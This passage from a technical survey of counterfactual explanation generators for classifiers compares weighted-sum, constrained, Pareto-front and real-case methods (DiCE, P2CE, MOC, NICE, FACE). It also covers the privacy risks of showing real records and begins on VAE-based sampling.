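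In the Freshmail study, marketing experts drew the graph, and DANCE could change only what recipients notice before opening a message, such as the subject line and the sending time. For one cosmetics campaign, it suggested removing the emojis and percentages from the subject line and sending the message at 8 a.m. instead of 11. DANCE found at least one successful change for 65 per cent of the poor campaigns (3,248 of 5,000).

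About 84 per cent of DANCE's counterfactuals changed a single feature, and the sending hour changed in 4,455 of roughly 5,190. Marketers who ask for several options may well get options that differ only in sending time. The experts' rules and the short list of features that DANCE could change both narrowed the choice, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

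## Weighted objectives, filters and Pareto fronts

DANCE adds its penalties together and minimises the total. Other generators set limits on some criteria or keep a range of trade-offs between them. The way a generator combines its criteria can change its advice as much as the choice of criteria.

Laugel and colleagues showed this with two criteria, closeness to the original input and the density of the target class around the counterfactual. They trained one classifier on an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons and another on Boston house prices, then picked one input at random from each dataset. For each input, they minimised a weighted sum of the two criteria, looked for the closest counterfactual above a minimum density, and looked for the densest one within a maximum distance. They also optimised each criterion alone. The resulting counterfactuals were scattered across the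 data, near different parts of the decision boundary. With only one input per dataset, the experiment illustrates the effect but does not measure it. Still, it means the advice an applicant receives can depend on a design decision that, according to Laugel and colleagues, developers rarely justify.

### DiCE's weighted sum

DiCE, the generator that Mothilal and colleagues published in 2020, searches for all $k$ counterfactuals at once by minimising

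$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell\big(f(x'_i), y'\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x'_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K)$$

The first term pushes each counterfactual towards the desired decision, the second keeps the set close to the original input, and the third rewards determinantal diversity. For an applicant who wants approval, $\ell$ is $\max(0,\ 1 - \mathrm{logit}\, f(x'))$, where the logit is the model's log-odds of approval. The loss is 1 when the predicted probability of approval is 0.5 and reaches zero at about 0.73.

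Mothilal and colleagues tried a grid of weights and settled on $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$. They used the same weights for every input because they thought it problematic to give users counterfactuals generated under different settings.

Suppose DiCE has found two identical counterfactuals, and it holds one fixed while moving the other straight away from the applicant. Each unit of movement adds 0.25 to the loss, because the distance term averages over the two counterfactuals and then halves the result. The gain from the determinant exceeds 0.25 per unit until the two are 1 unit apart, so the movement stops there. With $\lambda_2 = 2$ they would stop about 1.5 units apart, and with $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ about 0.6. A developer who sets the weights is therefore deciding how different the applicant's options should be, though few would be able to tell that from the numbers.

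DiCE starts its search from random points and runs gradient descent on the loss for at most 5,000 steps, so it works only for models whose gradients it can compute. Gradient descent changes values gradually, which doesn't suit categories such as renting or owning a home. DiCE therefore gives each category a number between 0 and 1, adds a heavy penalty unless the numbers for each feature sum to 1, and then picks the category with the largest number.

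The loss has no term for sparsity, because a count of changed features is hard to optimise. Instead, after the search, DiCE restores numerical features that have moved only slightly to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the decision stays the same. If a counterfactual cuts the loan term by nine months and the instalments by a tenth of a percentage point, this step may restore the original instalments.

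### What DiCE gained and what it left out

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 inputs, asking for up to ten counterfactuals for each. For neural networks, nearly 100 per cent of its counterfactuals were valid and unique on all four datasets. On data from LendingClub, a US company that arranges loans between individuals, their numerical features were up to eleven times as diverse as the baselines', one of which used the same loss without the diversity term. A simpler search restarted from random points also produced almost only valid counterfactuals on this dataset, so DiCE's advantage there was in diversity.

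DiCE's more diverse counterfactuals were farther from the original inputs. The post-hoc sparsity step brought them somewhat closer, but they then differed from one another in fewer features. For linear models, DiCE's counterfactuals were more diverse than those from a 2019 method based on integer programming, and on two datasets they were also closer to the original inputs.

DiCE's loss has no density term either, so its counterfactuals can be diverse but implausible. One input from the Adult census data was a single 22-year-old woman who had finished high school and worked 45 hours a week in a service job. One counterfactual for earning more than $50,000 changed her into a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Another kept her at 22 but had her married, working 57 hours a week and holding a professional degree.

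Mothilal and colleagues checked the whole set of counterfactuals against two rules, that nobody can lose a degree and that nobody can gain one without getting older. Nearly 80 per cent of the counterfactuals changed the person's education, and over a third of those broke a rule. Among people who already had higher degrees, almost half of the changes to education broke a rule. The researchers noted that building the rules into the search would be more efficient than filtering afterwards.

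### Adding plausibility to the sum

The obvious repair is to add the missing terms. In 2025, Sanderson, Mao and Woo, in *DiPACE*, extended DiCE's loss to

$$L = L_{\text{valid}} + \lambda_1 (1 - \det K) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{plaus}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{prox}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{spars}}$$

with a further penalty to keep categories valid. They set all four weights to 0.5. A variant called DiPACE+ also has a threshold for each criterion, and makes the criterion's penalty 10 per cent larger while the counterfactuals miss the threshold. If the search settles on a poor result, the program adds random noise to the features that have changed and starts again from there.

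On a heart disease dataset, adding the thresholds raised diversity from 0.88 to 0.95, lowered implausibility from 0.58 to 0.44, and moved the counterfactuals closer to the original. Adding the random noise brought similar gains. Every criterion improved at once, so the search had evidently fallen short of its limit without these additions.

*GradCFA*, by the same three researchers, uses an almost identical loss. It also handles models with more than two classes, and it scores each feature's importance by averaging the slope of the model's output over the steps of the search. In the credit experiment, adding the plausibility term raised diversity from 0.88 to 0.96 and lowered implausibility from 0.54 to 0.37. Distance rose slightly, from 0.13 to 0.15. By contrast, adding a plausibility penalty to DANCE reduced diversity.

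The table combines both papers' results on the same dataset of credit applications. Higher values are better for diversity, and lower values are better for all other measures.

| Generator | Diversity | Distance | Share of features changed | Implausibility in *DiPACE* | Implausibility in *GradCFA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| DiCE | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
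| CARE | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| DiPACE+ | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 | – |
| GradCFA | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.18 | – | 0.37 |

The three older generators have identical scores in both papers on every measure except plausibility. The researchers presumably reused their earlier results but scored plausibility differently the second time. That change may help explain why DiPACE+ leads DiCE by 0.34 on implausibility while GradCFA leads it by only 0.14.

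The measure itself has a flaw, at least as both papers print it. For each counterfactual, it takes the average distance $\bar d$ to the nearest real records and rescales it:

$$\frac{\bar d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest distances to those same records. The score is 0.5 whether the three nearest records lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 or at 101, 102 and 103. A counterfactual can therefore be far from all real data and still score well, unless the software uses fixed limits.

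The comparison also favours the new methods because GradCFA's designers tuned its settings on the test data and scored every generator on the quantities that GradCFA minimises.

### What a plausibility penalty lets through

A penalty discourages implausible examples without forbidding them, and some of GradCFA's published examples are impossible. A model classed a 19-year-old as overweight, and all five counterfactuals reduced the person's weight but also made them 3 to 10 centimetres shorter. In a counterfactual for a fetal heart recording, the minimum heart rate (151.3) was higher than the maximum (143.8).

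GradCFA lets users lock a feature such as height, restrict its range or allow it to change in only one direction. None of these options would exclude the heart recording, because each applies to one feature at a time and the fault is in the combination of two features.

Restricting how features can change also shows how much of a set's diversity is useful. Sanderson and colleagues published five counterfactuals for a refused credit applicant, and every one changed the applicant's ethnicity and record of past defaults. They then repeated the search with those features, sex and citizenship fixed, age and years of employment allowed only to rise, and income capped. Diversity fell from 0.93 to 0.16, and implausibility rose from 0.35 to 0.78. Most of the original diversity evidently came from changes that no applicant could make.

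A more basic difficulty with weights is that a year on a loan, a changed feature and a unit of density share no common unit, so there is no natural way to weigh them against each other. Laugel and colleagues add that an applicant who receives the result of a weighted sum may not realise that it only partly follows the causal rules, or that it breaks some of them to make the change easier.

### Filtering afterwards is not the same as constraining the search

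A hard constraint removes the need to weight plausibility against the other objectives. The developer decides what counts as plausible, and the generator searches for the best counterfactuals that qualify. Artelt and Hammer, for example, required a minimum density. Running an ordinary generator and deleting the implausible results takes less work, but it can produce very different counterfactuals.

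Suppose a loan applicant has only two valid counterfactuals, A and B, each scored on two criteria, such as the size of the change and the number of features changed. Lower scores are better. A scores (1, 2) but is implausible, while B scores (2, 3) and is plausible. A *dominates* B, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates, which here is only A. The applicant receives nothing if the bank removes implausible candidates after the generator returns the front, but receives B if the generator removes them before comparing scores.

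de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, make this point and build their generator around it. One of their examples shows the effect in practice. A neural network had predicted a low income for an unmarried person without a degree who worked 30 hours a week. An earlier generator, MAPOCAM, found a front of five counterfactuals without considering plausibility. An outlier test rejected four of them, so filtering would have left one, in which the person had a degree and was married. P2CE applied the outlier test during the search and found three. One was the same as MAPOCAM's survivor. Another replaced the degree with a 52-hour week, and the third with a 36-hour week and a capital gain of $7,520.

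DiCE produced four counterfactuals for this person, and all four failed the test, so no filter could have selected an acceptable one from the set. Two required working 97 hours a week.

### How P2CE searches

P2CE allows each feature a limited list of values. Ten values for each of 21 features would give $10^{21}$ combinations, too many to check, so the program uses *branch and bound*. It builds counterfactuals one feature at a time and abandons a partial one as soon as it has ruled out any worthwhile way to complete it.

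When P2CE reaches a point that the model would approve, it uses an isolation forest to check whether the point is an outlier. It keeps the point if it isn't and otherwise continues the search, because a further change can bring the point back among the data. For instance, someone with a very large income for their age becomes more ordinary if they are also older.

P2CE uses four tests to decide when to abandon a partial counterfactual. One compares it with the solutions already found, using three objectives: the average change in the numerical features, the largest change in any of them, and the number of features changed. None of these can fall as the changes grow, so P2CE can drop a partial counterfactual if an existing solution already matches or beats it on all three. Another test limits the number of changed features, and this limit was three in the experiments with a single objective.

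The isolation forest provides a third test, since it can be applied to an incomplete record. Where a tree splits on a feature that has no value yet, the forest follows both branches. If the record is an outlier whatever values the remaining features take, the search doesn't need to try them.

The last test estimates the highest score that the model could still give. It uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into a contribution $\phi_i$ from each feature. If $O$ is the set of features that the search may still change, the estimate is

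$$f(x) + \sum_{i \in O} \big( \bar\phi_i - \phi_i(x) \big)$$

where $\bar\phi_i$ is the largest contribution that feature $i$ makes anywhere in a large sample. Suppose the model approves scores of at least 0.5, the current score is 0.35, and the two remaining features could add at most 0.05 and 0.04. The best reachable score is 0.44, so the program moves on.

MAPOCAM could make such estimates only for tree-based models and for models in which raising a feature always moves the score in the same direction. P2CE's version works for any model but is less certain, because it leaves out a term that an exact bound would include, the change in the contributions of the features that the search has already set. de Oliveira and colleagues argue that this term is small because only a few features change. But one feature can change a lot, and if the estimate is too low, P2CE will discard a branch that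 contains a good counterfactual.

### What the constraint cost

The researchers tested P2CE on 50 people from each of three datasets. They measured the quality of each front by its *hypervolume*, the share of the space of possible costs that the front improves on (higher is better). They measured plausibility with a stronger outlier detector, fitted to separate data, to keep the evaluation separate from P2CE. In the table, "trees" means a gradient-boosted tree model and "network" means a neural network.

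| Dataset and model | Hypervolume: MAPOCAM | Hypervolume: P2CE | Hypervolume: DiCE | Outliers: MAPOCAM | Outliers: P2CE | Outliers: DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, trees | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| Taiwan credit cards, trees | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 13% | 6% | 83% |
| Adult, trees | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 14% | 1% | 90% |
| German Credit, network | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 14% | 5% | 20% |
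| Taiwan credit cards, network | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 11% | 1% | 93% |
| Adult, network | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 58% | 11% | 87% |

In five of the six cases, P2CE's hypervolume was no more than 0.02 below MAPOCAM's, and P2CE usually returned far fewer outliers. In the sixth case, Adult with the tree model, its hypervolume was 0.10 lower. P2CE was also much faster on neural networks, taking 0.8 seconds per person on the Taiwan data compared with nearly two minutes for MAPOCAM.

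DiCE's low hypervolume is weaker evidence against it, because the measure covers only the three costs and DiCE accepts higher costs in return for diversity, which the researchers did not report. They also used a version of DiCE that relies on genetic search instead of gradient descent. DiCE's outlier rates of 83 to 93 per cent on the two larger datasets are harder to explain this way.

A simpler test, with a logistic regression and one cost function, isolates the effect of the constraint because it does not use SHAP. The test used 50 people per dataset. On Adult, the share of outliers fell from 16 to 2 per cent and the average distance rose by about a quarter. On the Taiwan data, the share of outliers fell from 8 to 6 per cent, a difference of one person, and the average distance hardly changed.

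### Keeping the whole front

P2CE treats plausibility as a condition to meet. A generator can instead treat it as another criterion on the Pareto front, so that the user sees how much worse a more typical example does on the other criteria. The front can also include compromises that minimizing a weighted sum would never select. For example, suppose three counterfactuals have distance and implausibility scores of (1, 9), (6, 6) and (9, 1). None dominates another, but for any choice of weights, one of the two extremes has a lower total than the middle one. With equal weights, the extremes each score 5 and the middle one scores 6.

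Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, presented what they believed was the first generator to treat the search this way. Their method, MOC, minimises four quantities separately:

- the gap between the model's score and the desired range of scores
- the distance from the original input
- the number of features changed
- the distance to the nearest real record

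Both distances are averages over the features. A numerical feature contributes the difference between the two values divided by the feature's range, and a categorical one contributes 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. The nearest real record can belong to any class, so a counterfactual can score well by resembling another refused applicant.

MOC adapts NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002. It begins with a population of altered inputs, and is more likely to change the features that most affect the model's score for this person. In each generation it mixes the features of existing candidates, alters some at random, and occasionally resets a feature to its original value to limit the number of changes. It then ranks the candidates, putting first those that no other candidate dominates, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on. The best ranks survive, and where only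 part of a rank fits, the algorithm keeps the candidates in less crowded areas.

NSGA-II measures crowding by how similar the candidates' scores are on the criteria. Dandl and colleagues added similarity in feature values and gave the two equal weight, so two candidates with similar scores can both survive if they describe different people. They also added an optional way to alter candidates more realistically. For each feature, a tree model fitted to the data generates new values that suit the candidate's other features, such as a longer term for a larger loan. Automated tuning of MOC's settings on six other datasets turned this option on. *counterfactuals* (2023) describes an R package that includes MOC and lets users fix features or limit their ranges.

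A Pareto front includes invalid candidates because validity is one of the criteria. The original application is always on the front, since no other candidate is at distance zero from it. MOC can rank candidates last if they miss the desired score by too much, but users still have to remove the invalid ones at the end.

### A front for images

For images, the criteria have to measure something other than pixels. Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and Díaz-Rodríguez (2023) used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In the version best suited to this purpose, the generator also takes a list of attributes, such as hair colour or facial expression, and redraws a photograph to match them.

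The search changes the attributes, and the generator produces the new image. If $\delta$ is the list of changes, the three criteria are the size of $\delta$, the plausibility of the new image according to the discriminator, and *adversarial power*, which is how strongly the new image changes the output of the model under examination. A genetic algorithm searches for the Pareto front. Because the attributes have names, a developer can see what a counterfactual changed. If every image that changes the model's output from "man" to "woman" has blond hair, the model has probably learned to associate blond hair with women.

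Del Ser and colleagues applied the method to six classification tasks with images and three-dimensional shapes. They found a trade-off between the three criteria, and the counterfactuals revealed biases in what the models had learned. However, the plausibility score depends on the GAN, because its discriminator learned to detect the faults of one particular generator and can miss other kinds.

### Varied compromises and varied advice

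The counterfactuals on a Pareto front can make different trade-offs between the objectives and still give similar advice, as an example from Dandl and colleagues shows. A woman of 22 wanted to borrow 5,951 marks over 48 months to buy a radio or television, and the model gave her a probability of 0.41 of being a good risk. MOC found 136 counterfactuals, of which 82 reached the required 0.5. These 82 differed in how far they were from her original case, how many features they changed and how closely they resembled real cases, but all of them shortened the loan and 86 per cent also reduced the amount.

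Dandl and colleagues see some value in such repetition. If many otherwise different counterfactuals change the same feature, the user can be more confident that this feature matters to the decision. That is useful to a developer, and to an applicant who can change the feature. But an applicant who can't afford to repay faster can't act on any of the 82 counterfactuals.

This follows from how the front is defined. Suppose that shortening a loan to 18, 15 or 12 months makes the counterfactual steadily more typical and steadily more distant from the original. All three versions belong on the front, though they amount to the same action. Now suppose that the applicant could either shorten the loan, which scores (2, 3) on two objectives where lower is better, or find a guarantor, which scores (2.1, 3.1). Finding a guarantor is a real alternative with almost the same scores, but the shorter loan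 dominates it, so it isn't on the front. MOC favors candidates in uncrowded areas of feature space, but it may not keep the guarantor option, because it uses this preference only to choose between candidates of the same rank.

Fronts also leave the applicant with too many options to read. Dandl and colleagues summarise theirs in charts, such as a map of how the model's score varies with loan amount and term. To give a single answer, a bank can choose the counterfactual closest to an imaginary one with the best value on every criterion. But measuring closeness requires the bank to decide how much a unit of each criterion counts, which means choosing weights again.

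In CARE, as Laugel and colleagues describe it, the user ranks the criteria by importance and the generator optimises them in that order. This avoids results that are mediocre on every criterion, which they regard as a risk of any compromise. Ranking suits criteria that people understand, such as how many things they would have to change, but few applicants could say where the density of the training data should rank.

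A bank could get more varied advice from the same search by comparing counterfactuals only with others that change the same features. It would first discard the implausible ones, then keep the best from each group. Because the bank would no longer rank adding a guarantor against shortening the loan, the applicant would see a few options that call for different actions.

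## Building explanations from real cases

Most of the generators described so far invent new values for the applicant and then penalise or reject implausible results. A bank could instead search its records for an approved applicant who resembles the refused one, and show that person's data. Researchers call such a record a *native counterfactual*, and an invented one a *synthetic counterfactual*.

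Unless the record contains an error, a native counterfactual describes a real person, so it needs no further test of plausibility. It may still describe someone the applicant cannot become. The range of counterfactuals is also limited to the bank's records of people similar to the applicant. This helps explain why the version of DiCE that searches real cases was more plausible but much less diverse than DiCoFlex.

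Yuan and colleagues reached this limit with the 41-year-old from the census data. When they held marital status, race, sex and country of origin fixed, DiCE-KDTree, which returns only real records, found no counterfactual. For a typical German Credit applicant, it found four of the five they requested. They conclude that synthetic counterfactuals have better validity, but their wider results are less clear. DiCE-KDTree found at least one valid counterfactual for 76 per cent of the lower-income people they tested, the same share as two synthetic versions of DiCE. Only Alibi-CFRL did better, with 97 per cent.

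### How rare good real cases are

Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, imagine an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The app puts an 80 kg man over the limit after he drinks six units in an hour on an empty stomach. In one real case under the limit, the only difference is that the man drank the six units in an hour and a half. In another, a woman drank 6.5 units over three hours after a full meal. The second case differs in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Keane and Smyth therefore call a native counterfactual (a real case with the opposite outcome) good only if it differs from the original in at most two features. They based this two-feature maximum on research into how people learn categories, and had not tested it on explanations.

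They then compared every pair of cases from different classes in 20 standard datasets. In 19 of them, fewer than 1 per cent of pairs differed in only one or two features; in the alcohol dataset, 1.5 per cent did. In the German Credit data, about 99.9 per cent of the 177,000 pairs differed in more than four features.

These figures make good cases look scarcer than they are. The comparison required exact matches, so loans of 1,371 and 1,372 marks counted as different. An applicant also needs only one good case, so even a small share of all pairs can be enough. In the alcohol data, each case can be paired with about 4,000 cases of the other class, so 1.5 per cent amounts to roughly 60 good counterfactuals per case.

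The share of cases with at least one good counterfactual is more informative. Keane and Smyth calculated it for five datasets, treating values within 1 or 2 per cent of each other as equal. The average was about 11 per cent, so nearly nine people in ten would still have no simple real example.

### Borrowing a change from similar people

Keane and Smyth's remedy is to reuse the few good pairs that exist. Suppose the bank's records contain two very similar applicants, one refused a 24-month loan and the other approved for a 12-month loan. The method finds the pair whose refused applicant is most like the tenant and copies only the feature that differs, so the tenant's counterfactual is a 12-month loan with everything else unchanged. If the decision is still a refusal, the method tries the loan terms of other approved applicants, starting with the nearest, until the decision changes or none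 are left.

On the five datasets, copying from the nearest pair raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual from 11 to just over 40 per cent, and trying further values raised it to just under 94 per cent. On a dataset of 6,400 wines, 559 reusable pairs were enough to raise the share from 6 to almost 90 per cent.

A single pair provides only one kind of change. Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, extended the method to use changes from several of the nearest pairs, so that one pair might provide a shorter term and another lower instalments. They tested it on ten datasets, including ones on credit, heart disease and abalone shells, using between 1 and 100 pairs. With enough pairs, more than 80 per cent of cases in every dataset had a good counterfactual, and the average share was almost twice that of the earlier method.

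The counterfactuals are sparse because the method lets them change at most two features (three in a second set of tests). Smyth and Keane measured diversity as the share of all features that change in at least one of a person's counterfactuals. It ranged from about 25 per cent on the credit data to over 80 per cent on the abalone data, and averaged three times that of the earlier method. Much of this gain was inevitable. A single pair can change at most two features, so with 20 features its score cannot exceed 10 per cent, and adding pairs can never lower a person's score. The measure also covers every counterfactual the method generates, so a short list chosen for the applicant could be much less varied.

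The evidence on plausibility is weaker. Smyth and Keane used distance as a stand-in for it, dividing the distance from the original to the new counterfactual by the distance between the two members of the borrowed pair. This ratio was about a third of what the simplest form of the earlier method produced, but it measures proximity instead of plausibility. They considered the usual plausibility tests irrelevant because every value comes from a real case. They left to later work a comparison with generators that invent values.

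### Real values in impossible combinations

An explanation that takes its values from real cases can still combine them in an unrealistic way. Suppose an approved applicant is 58 and has worked for the same employer for 30 years. If a generator copies only the 30 years into the 25-year-old's application, the result is a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job, which is impossible.

Correlated features cause the same problem, but it is harder to see. In the earlier income and savings example, the refused applicant is at (0, 0). Suppose the nearest approved record is at (2, 2), where about one applicant in eight is more unusual. Copying only that record's income gives (2, 0). The model approves this point, but almost no applicants are near it, and only about 1 in 37,000 is more unusual.

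A strict limit on the number of changes makes such combinations more likely, because it stops related features from changing together.

### From the applicant towards a real case

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) gives users some control over this problem. It first finds the nearest real case that has the desired class and that the model classifies correctly, then lists the features in which this case differs from the applicant. In each round, it tries copying each remaining feature separately from this case to the applicant, keeps the best result, and stops as soon as the model's decision changes. If it has to copy every feature, it ends at the real case itself, so it always finds a valid counterfactual.

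Let $\Delta f$ be the amount by which a step moves the model's score towards the desired class. The three main versions choose the step with the highest value of

$$R_{\text{spars}} = \Delta f, \qquad R_{\text{prox}} = \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta d}, \qquad R_{\text{plaus}} = \Delta f \cdot \big(e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}\big)$$

where $\Delta d$ is the distance that the step adds and $e$ is an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The third formula has an odd consequence. A step that moves the score the wrong way and also raises the error gets a positive reward, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A fourth version returns the real case unaltered.

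One example is a 52-year-old saleswoman who works 60 hours a week. A model places her in the lower income group. The nearest suitable real case is a 54-year-old woman who works 50 hours a week and has a capital gain of $5,178. The sparsity and proximity versions copy only the capital gain. The plausibility version also copies the age, probably because people with large capital gains tend to be older.

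Brughmans and colleagues compared NICE with six other methods on 40 datasets. The table gives average ranks among the ten methods for neural networks, where 1 is best. The last column shows how often the counterfactual also received the desired decision from a second model, a random forest trained on the same data.

| Method | Sparsity | Proximity | Plausibility: reconstruction error | Plausibility: distance to five nearest records | Valid for second model |
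|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, unaltered real case | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 | 1.92 | 94% |
| NICE, plausibility | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 2.76 | 81% |
| NICE, proximity | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 | 3.92 | 69% |
| NICE, sparsity | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 68% |
| DiCE | 3.67 | 4.85 | 6.61 | 6.92 | 55% |

Across the four versions of NICE, counterfactuals that follow the real case more closely are more plausible but change more of the input. DiCE's figures are harder to interpret, because it found a counterfactual for only 70 per cent of inputs and the researchers gave it the worst rank for the rest. The unaltered case may have an unfair advantage in the fifth column if the software counts it as one of its own neighbours.

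The last column matters to an applicant whose bank might replace its model before they reapply. The unaltered case leads partly because NICE selects a record that the model classified correctly. The What-If Tool, which returns the nearest real case whether or not it was classified correctly, scored 86 per cent.

A newer comparison suggests that real cases need not be especially far from the original. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares NICE, DiCE-KDTree, ordinary DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' method on four datasets. On three of them, the real records that DiCE-KDTree returned were closer to the original than ordinary DiCE's invented cases. On the Adult data, for instance, the average distance was 1.09 for DiCE-KDTree, 1.35 for ordinary DiCE and 0.92 for NICE. The researchers set DiCE to weight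 diversity ten times as heavily as proximity, which probably explains its greater distances.

NICE returns a single counterfactual, and Brughmans and colleagues did not measure diversity. A bank could generate several counterfactuals by starting NICE from different real cases, but it would have to check each one for impossible combinations of feature values.

### Paths through real cases

*FACE* returns a real case without recombining any values, and also considers how the applicant might get there. It treats every record as a point in a network and links records that lie close together. The cost of a link is

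$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat p\Big(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\Big) \cdot \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated density, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, at the midpoint between the two records. One unit of distance costs 0.7 where the density is 0.5 and 4.6 where it is 0.01, so a longer route through typical cases can be cheaper than a short cut across a gap.

The user can delete links that require changes no applicant could make, such as becoming younger. The possible endpoints are records that the model classifies as approved with enough confidence and that lie in a sufficiently dense region. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the shortest path to each of them. On images of handwritten digits, one path led from a zero through gradually changing zeros to an eight.

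Since the algorithm computes a weighted path length for every endpoint, a bank could offer several of them. The five with the shortest paths would often be near-duplicates, because neighbouring records have similar path lengths. For variety, the bank could choose the endpoint with the shortest path, discard those that require similar changes, and repeat. The FACE experiments plotted the five shortest paths on an artificial dataset but did not measure how much their endpoints differed.

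Under FACE, advice counts as actionable if such a path through dense data exists, an assumption that *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) states explicitly. But the records along a path usually belong to different people. For example, a path through tenants and homeowners aged 25, 30, 35 and 40 may stay in dense data throughout, but one person would need 15 years to follow it.

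### Sparse regions and small groups

All these methods work worst for unusual applicants. In one version of FACE, linking each record to at most two neighbours within a distance of 0.25 produced no counterfactual. Allowing four neighbours within 0.35 produced a good one, but allowing ten within 0.80 produced a bad one. A bank that loosens the settings until an isolated applicant gets an answer may therefore create links across the gaps that FACE is supposed to avoid.

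Members of small groups face the same difficulty. If few self-employed people have been approved, the nearest approved record may belong to an employee, and NICE would start copying that employee's features. A minimum density for endpoints could exclude the self-employed altogether. Past discrimination has a similar effect, because a bank that rarely lent to young tenants has few approved young tenants to use as examples.

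Memory limits can make this worse. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used a common implementation of FACE whose memory use grows with the square of the number of records, so it ran FACE on only a sample of the data. A random sample of a small group may have too few records to form a path. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) builds a small network from the applicant towards a known counterfactual instead of using the full network. It can also require a minimum density along each whole link, whereas FACE checks only the midpoint.

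### Whose record is it?

A native counterfactual shows one customer's data to another. In *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) call the resulting threat an explanation linkage attack. Someone who knows a neighbour's age, job and housing could recognise the neighbour in a counterfactual and learn their savings and credit history. People in small groups are easiest to recognise.

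Diversity increases the privacy risk, since five native counterfactuals expose up to five people. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) notes that diverse sets also reveal more of the model's decision boundary, even when the examples are synthetic.

Babaei and colleagues measured two kinds of exposure. They counted how many training records each counterfactual matched exactly, and they tested whether an attacker with only a collection of counterfactuals could tell who was in the training data. An attack score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. HELOC is a dataset about home-equity credit.

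| Method | Matches: Adult | Matches: COMPAS | Matches: HELOC | Attack: Adult | Attack: COMPAS | Attack: HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE-KDTree | 1.22 | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.509 | 0.624 | 0.534 |
| NICE | 0.76 | 3.02 | 0.00 | 0.514 | 0.615 | 0.515 |
| DiCE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.512 | 0.602 | 0.491 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.513 | 0.694 | 0.495 |

NICE's mixtures often matched real records on COMPAS, which has only eight features, but almost never on HELOC, which has 23. Matching several identical records reveals less than matching just one, because it doesn't single anyone out.

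The researchers conclude that realistic counterfactuals are more vulnerable to the attack, but these scores only weakly support that. Most are close to what guessing would achieve, and on COMPAS the attack worked best against Wachter and colleagues' method, whose counterfactuals matched no real records. On HELOC, where the results fit the conclusion better, an attacker who accepted a 1 per cent false alarm rate could use DiCE-KDTree's counterfactuals to identify 4.7 per cent of the people in the training data, compared with 0.9 per cent using ordinary DiCE's.

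Low attack scores do not resolve the linkage objection, because the attack tests whether a particular person is in the training data. An applicant who receives a native counterfactual already has someone's full record and only needs to work out whose it is. Goethals and colleagues proposed *k-anonymous* counterfactuals, which are general enough to fit at least $k$ people. Replacing exact values with ranges has a similar effect, but the applicant then learns only that savings of, say, 500 to 1,000 marks would help, not how much is enough.

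## Sampling from generative models

A bank that does not want to show one customer's record to another can use a generative model to invent its examples instead.

The most common generative model in this field is the *variational autoencoder*, or VAE. Its *encoder* turns each record into a code, and its *decoder* turns the code back into a record. During training, a VAE adds random noise to each code, so the decoder learns to decode a small region around each one. A term in the training objective pulls these regions towards a simple distribution, usually a bell curve around the origin. After training, the decoder should turn almost any point drawn from that bell curve into a realistic record.

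Such a model could produce examples that are both plausible and diverse, because its decoder has learned to generate records like those in the training data, and different latent points can yield different records. In practice, the decoder is reliable only near the codes it was trained on, so spreading the latent points too widely can produce implausible records, such as a loan of −333 marks for our tenant. Latent points that are far apart can also decode to nearly the same advice.

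### Random starts in a latent ball

Ley and colleagues, who looked for ways to reduce a model's uncertainty, tested the idea in a simple form. They built on CLUE, a method that Antorán and colleagues published in 2021. CLUE searches the latent space of a VAE for a code $z$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}\big(\mu(z)\big) + d\big(\mu(z), x_0\big)$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the decoded input, $\mathcal{H}$ is the classifier's uncertainty about it, and $d$ is its distance from the original input $x_0$. Given a smudged digit that could be a seven or a nine, CLUE returns one clearer digit.

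δ-CLUE looks for many answers within a fixed distance $\delta$ of the original's code:

1. Encode the original input as $z_0$.
2. Pick a random direction and a random distance up to $\delta$, and start from that point.
3. Decode the point, measure the classifier's uncertainty, and move the code a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. If the step leaves the ball of radius $\delta$ around $z_0$, pull the code back to the surface of the ball.
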